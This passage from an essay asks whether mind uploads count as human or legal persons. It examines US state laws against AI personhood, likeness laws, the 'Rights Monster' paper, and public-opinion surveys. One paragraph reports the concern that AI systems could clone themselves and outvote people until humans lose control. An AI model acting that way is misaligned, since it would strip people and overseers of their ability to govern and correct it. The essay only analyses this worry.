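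The scheme's treatment of people who could not pass its test is more worrying. If, as Fuller writes, "every candidate being will need to earn the status of 'human'", newborns and people with severe dementia could lose a status they now have without being tested. Fuller mentions a way out in discussing the Catholic philosopher Wennemann, for whom belonging to *Homo sapiens* is sufficient but not necessary for being human. This view would keep the protection that the 1948 Declaration gives and let other beings qualify too. The damaged upload would still be excluded, since it belongs to no species and would fail any test.

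### State laws against AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills to deny legal personhood to AI systems or declare that they are not conscious. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have each enacted one, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

The sponsors had concerns other than uploads. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, recounts how Representative Tammy Nichols warned her colleagues in Idaho about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Tennessee's sponsors were worried about chatbots on ballots, robot chief executives and deaths linked to AI companions, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But a court would have to apply the legislators' wording, which could easily cover an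 upload. The table gives the four laws and a prominent bill from Ohio, which had not become law by September 2026.

| State | Status | Main wording | Would it cover Mara's upload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | AI and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" | Probably, though there is an argument if the upload is Mara |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | A general definition of "person" | Less clear |
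| Utah | In force since May 2024 | No court or legislature may grant or recognise legal personhood in AI or an inanimate object | Almost certainly |
| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | "Person" does not include AI, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine | Yes |
| Ohio | Bill | AI is any system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" | Almost certainly |

North Dakota's law is weaker than the others. Liebman explains that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill and replaced it with a definition for interpreting the state's code, though AI Frontiers counts the law as a ban.

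An upload may not be "artificial intelligence", because engineers built the machine but copied the intelligence from a woman who had it naturally. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), the chapter that contains the ban, doesn't define the term. Another chapter, the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2026), defines it as any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions affect real or virtual surroundings. That definition applies only within its own chapter, but a judge might well borrow it, and the upload meets it by making decisions such as whether to phone Mara's daughter. Even if the upload's lawyer won this point, the state could still call the upload an inanimate object. The lawyer might reply that something that can be frightened isn't inanimate, but in ordinary English the word mostly means "not alive".

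Utah's chapter also defines "human being" as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. It uses the term only in the last of its 11 prohibited categories, which covers any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being. Domains are the broadest groups into which biologists sort living things, so this category includes mushrooms and bacteria but not uploads. The chapter therefore does not generally require a legal person to be human, a requirement that would conflict with the legal personhood of companies. The bill's sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, nevertheless told a Senate committee that the bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it".

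Liebman uses that remark to show how far the legislators were from what he calls the orthodox theory, on which a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. Ships and towns can be persons in this sense. A state can therefore deny legal personhood to Mara's upload without taking a position on whether it is human, just as granting personhood to a ship doesn't make the ship human. Liebman thinks legislators are instead using personhood in the new laws to enforce the boundary between human beings and everything else. If he is right, they are taking a position on who is one of us, but through a concept that was never meant to settle that question.

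Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2026), the state may not *grant* personhood to an AI. Suppose Mara, who lives in Boise, has a destructive scan. If the upload is Mara, her lawyer could argue that she doesn't need Idaho to grant her personhood, because she has been a person since birth. Toomey's *Legal Personal Identity* offers some support for this. Scholars usually assume that private law identifies people by their bodies, but Toomey argues that it implicitly relies on something like people's own narratives of who they are. An upload that continued Mara's narrative might then keep her contracts and debts, at least until somebody made a second copy with the same narrative.

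Lawyers for Idaho could reply that its law expressly preserves the status of companies and other organisations that the state recognised before July 2022, but has no such provision for people who have become software. Utah's law leaves less room for the argument because it also bars courts from *recognising* legal personhood in an AI. A Utah judge could be convinced that the upload was Mara and still be unable to treat her as a legal person.

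Tennessee's law is the broadest. FastDemocracy (2025) summarises it as enacted, and the list in the table covers an upload whether it is described as a program, as the hardware it runs on, or as the machine they form together. The bill as introduced, in LegiPlex's copy, went further by defining a "natural person" as an "individual living member of the species, homo sapiens", and life as a condition that includes the capacity for growth and reproduction. On that wording, case (b) would be easy and case (a) very hard. A woman with a few electronic neurons is not a machine, but if the surgeons went on to replace her whole brain and then the rest of her, a Tennessee court would have to decide which operation turned her into "any type of machine".

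*Ohio House Bill 469*, an online analysis of the bill, gives a definition that covers any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions. Researchers distinguish emulating a mind from simulating one, but a court would be unlikely to exclude an upload from the bill on that ground. According to AI Frontiers, the bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told reporters that even the ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". Claggett bases his view on the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God, so he would presumably not count a donkey as human even if it could reason well. Oderberg reaches almost exactly the opposite verdict on Locke's rational parrot.

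These laws are poor evidence of a considered public judgement on uploads. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces a Washington bill to a local vote that gave legal rights to a river. The bill's list of 11 prohibited categories came from Utah, so AI appeared next to atmospheric gases and the weather. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri use the same list. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on all the bills, adds that they have faced almost no organised opposition and had little input from experts on consciousness.

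*Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have also adopted laws that treat embryos as people. These legislators can't be basing personhood on mental abilities, since an embryo has none and a lucid upload would have all of Mara's. Both decisions would make sense if they were basing it on being a human organism. In effect, the two states have adopted something close to the species view, though a later legislature could repeal these laws.

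### Copies as likenesses

Other laws already cover copies of particular people, and they treat the copy as belonging to the person copied. According to the law firm Orrick, people in Tennessee can sue anyone who knowingly makes their voice or likeness available to the public without authorisation, and they can also sue over tools whose primary purpose is to produce such likenesses. Utah added provisions on "identity replication" in May 2026, according to the tracker UnGovr. A 2024 California law on dead performers defines a digital replica as a "computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" of someone's voice or appearance.

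This approach suits case (e). If a company sells conversations with a model of Mara, the people with a complaint are Mara and, after her death, her family. It suits uploads much less well. In case (c), if the copy gave a radio interview, Mara could perhaps sue the station for broadcasting her voice. The law would not recognize the copy's reply that the voice is also its own. If Mara had been a famous actress and had undergone a destructive scan in California, a studio might need her heirs' permission before the upload could appear in a film as itself.

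Legislators wrote the laws on unauthorised replicas to stop fraud and to protect actors' livelihoods from recordings and models that nobody takes for people, so these laws shouldn't be read as a ruling that a copy can't be someone. A likeness of a person can also be a person. Identical twins have the same face and sometimes nearly the same voice, and no court would treat one as an unauthorised replica of the other.

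*A Computational Systems Framework for AI-Mediated Identity and Human Continuity* (Tirkey, 2026) proposes a framework that falls between likeness law and personhood. Tirkey finds that the law in the United States, the European Union and India ties personhood to biological existence, which leaves gaps when digital versions of people persist after their deaths or when technology preserves their minds. The framework's five principles are identity continuity, control over the integrity of one's information, advance consent to future uses, human dignity, and accountability for algorithms.

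Under a scheme like this, Mara could decide in advance what anyone may do with her scan, and a company could not quietly edit her opinions. This would help her, but Tirkey keeps human legal personhood separate from AI systems and describes the copies as "computational representations of human identity" that may go on having social, economic and legal significance. The scheme protects the continuity of a human being who existed, but it is less clear what it offers an upload that disagrees with the instructions Mara left. If Mara consented to deletion after ten years and the upload then asks to continue, a principle of future-oriented consent seems to favour deletion, even though nobody would let a woman's signature at 70 authorise killing her at 80 against her will.

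### Hoel and Aguirre's test

The most detailed recent case against AI personhood, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), rests on consciousness, and so treats uploads quite differently from how the state laws treat them. The paper distinguishes two routes to legal personhood. Natural persons have inalienable rights because of what they are, while juristic persons, such as companies, have some rights because it is useful for them to. Lawyers traditionally trace this distinction to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote around 1250 that a monastery could hold certain rights although it had no soul.

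Hoel and Aguirre argue that an AI could qualify for natural personhood only if it had a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and includes strongly positive and negative feelings. They think the architecture of current artificial neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. Even if today's leading systems were conscious, they argue, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness, and the swarm-like way these systems now operate makes this worse.

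Hoel and Aguirre are arguing about frontier AI systems, not emulations, and each of these points is weaker against an upload. Mara's upload would have the organisation of her brain, so an objection to the architecture of language models doesn't directly apply to it. If it is conscious, it presumably has a single stream of experience in which it can be happy or frightened, as she could. A thousand copies would be a thousand separate subjects rather than a swarm. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, a summary of the paper, Hoel (2026) writes that it would be wrong to rule out AI personhood "merely because 'silicon.'" By this test, a conscious upload is a good candidate for natural personhood, but the damaged one that can no longer reason might not be, because Hoel and Aguirre tie personhood to rational and intelligent subjects.

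Their practical argument is less favourable to uploads. They fear that giving AI almost any rights would lead to giving it more, until human beings lost control. Hoel gives the example of AIs that clone themselves and outvote everyone, which uploads could also do, as Mara's 1,000 copies did in the referendum. Hoel concludes that, at least in the short term, only conscious human beings and their organisations should hold such powers. Whether this includes Mara's upload depends on whether it is a conscious human being, and the argument about control gives no way to decide that.

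Two of their recommendations are hard to apply to uploads. They want natural persons to stay in control of AI systems, but someone would have to decide whether an upload may exercise that control or must be under it. They also recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying AI systems personhood does them no injustice. That is sensible advice for a company designing a customer-service program, but anyone who followed it while making an upload would have to give up on reproducing the person's mental life.

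### Surveys and experiments

If recognition matters at all, it would help to know whether ordinary people would recognise an upload. The closest large surveys are the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys of American adults. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 1,232 people surveyed in 2021 and another 2,268 in two surveys in 2023. The samples were meant to represent the country.

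In a 2023 survey, one in five respondents believed that some AI systems were already sentient. 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on creating it. A person can consistently want to prevent a kind of being from existing and to protect any that do exist, as many people do with cloned babies. But these answers predate the AI systems of 2026 and concern sentient AI in general, most of which would not come from a human being.

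The surveys also covered how much moral concern people should show for various kinds of AI, including exact digital copies of human brains. This item is the closest to Mara's upload, but it measures moral concern rather than membership in humanity. A respondent might feel great concern for a brain copy because it can suffer, as they would for a dog, without considering it human. Another might consider it human and still feel little concern, as people often do for strangers. The phrase "digital copy" may also make people think of a file. They might well answer differently if asked about "a woman whose mind now runs on a computer", which describes the same thing.

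In *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018), psychologists led by Michael Laakasuo ran four studies in which people read a story about a scientist who uploads a mind to a computer, then judged whether this was morally acceptable. People who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared more about purity, tended to condemn it, while those who knew more science fiction tended to approve. The team's later study of 1,007 people, *Would You Exchange Your Soul for Immortality?* (2023), found least approval among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things.

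These findings are about the act of uploading, and people can condemn an act without thinking less of its result. Someone who thinks it wrong to conceive a child by adultery usually still considers the child human. But if approval of uploading depends on disgust and a taste for science fiction, public acceptance of uploads might depend on them too, and neither affects whether an upload deserves acceptance. That is a further reason not to let recognition decide more than the borderline cases.

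Neither research programme directly measures whether people consider an upload human. The surveys of philosophers and biostasis practitioners don't either, since they measure views on whether a person would survive. A study that did would need to separate questions that people tend to conflate. Researchers could describe each of Mara's five successors to a different group and ask whether the successor is a human being, whether it is a person, whether it is Mara, and how wrong it would be to delete it. They could also include a damaged upload and a mind designed from scratch with the same abilities, to test whether human origin matters to people when abilities are equal. If respondents protected the damaged upload more than the designed mind, they would be treating origin as important in itself, whether or not they called the upload human.

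Such results would help anyone drafting a law, and they would show which account of humanity is closest to what people already think. They could also correct philosophers who call a verdict intuitive when hardly anyone else shares it. But they couldn't show that the majority was right. A large majority against uploads would not make them any less human, just as a majority of slaveholders did not make the people they enslaved any less human. Most respondents would also be judging a being they had never met and perhaps couldn't imagine well, and opinions might change quickly once some of them had regular contact with an uploaded parent.
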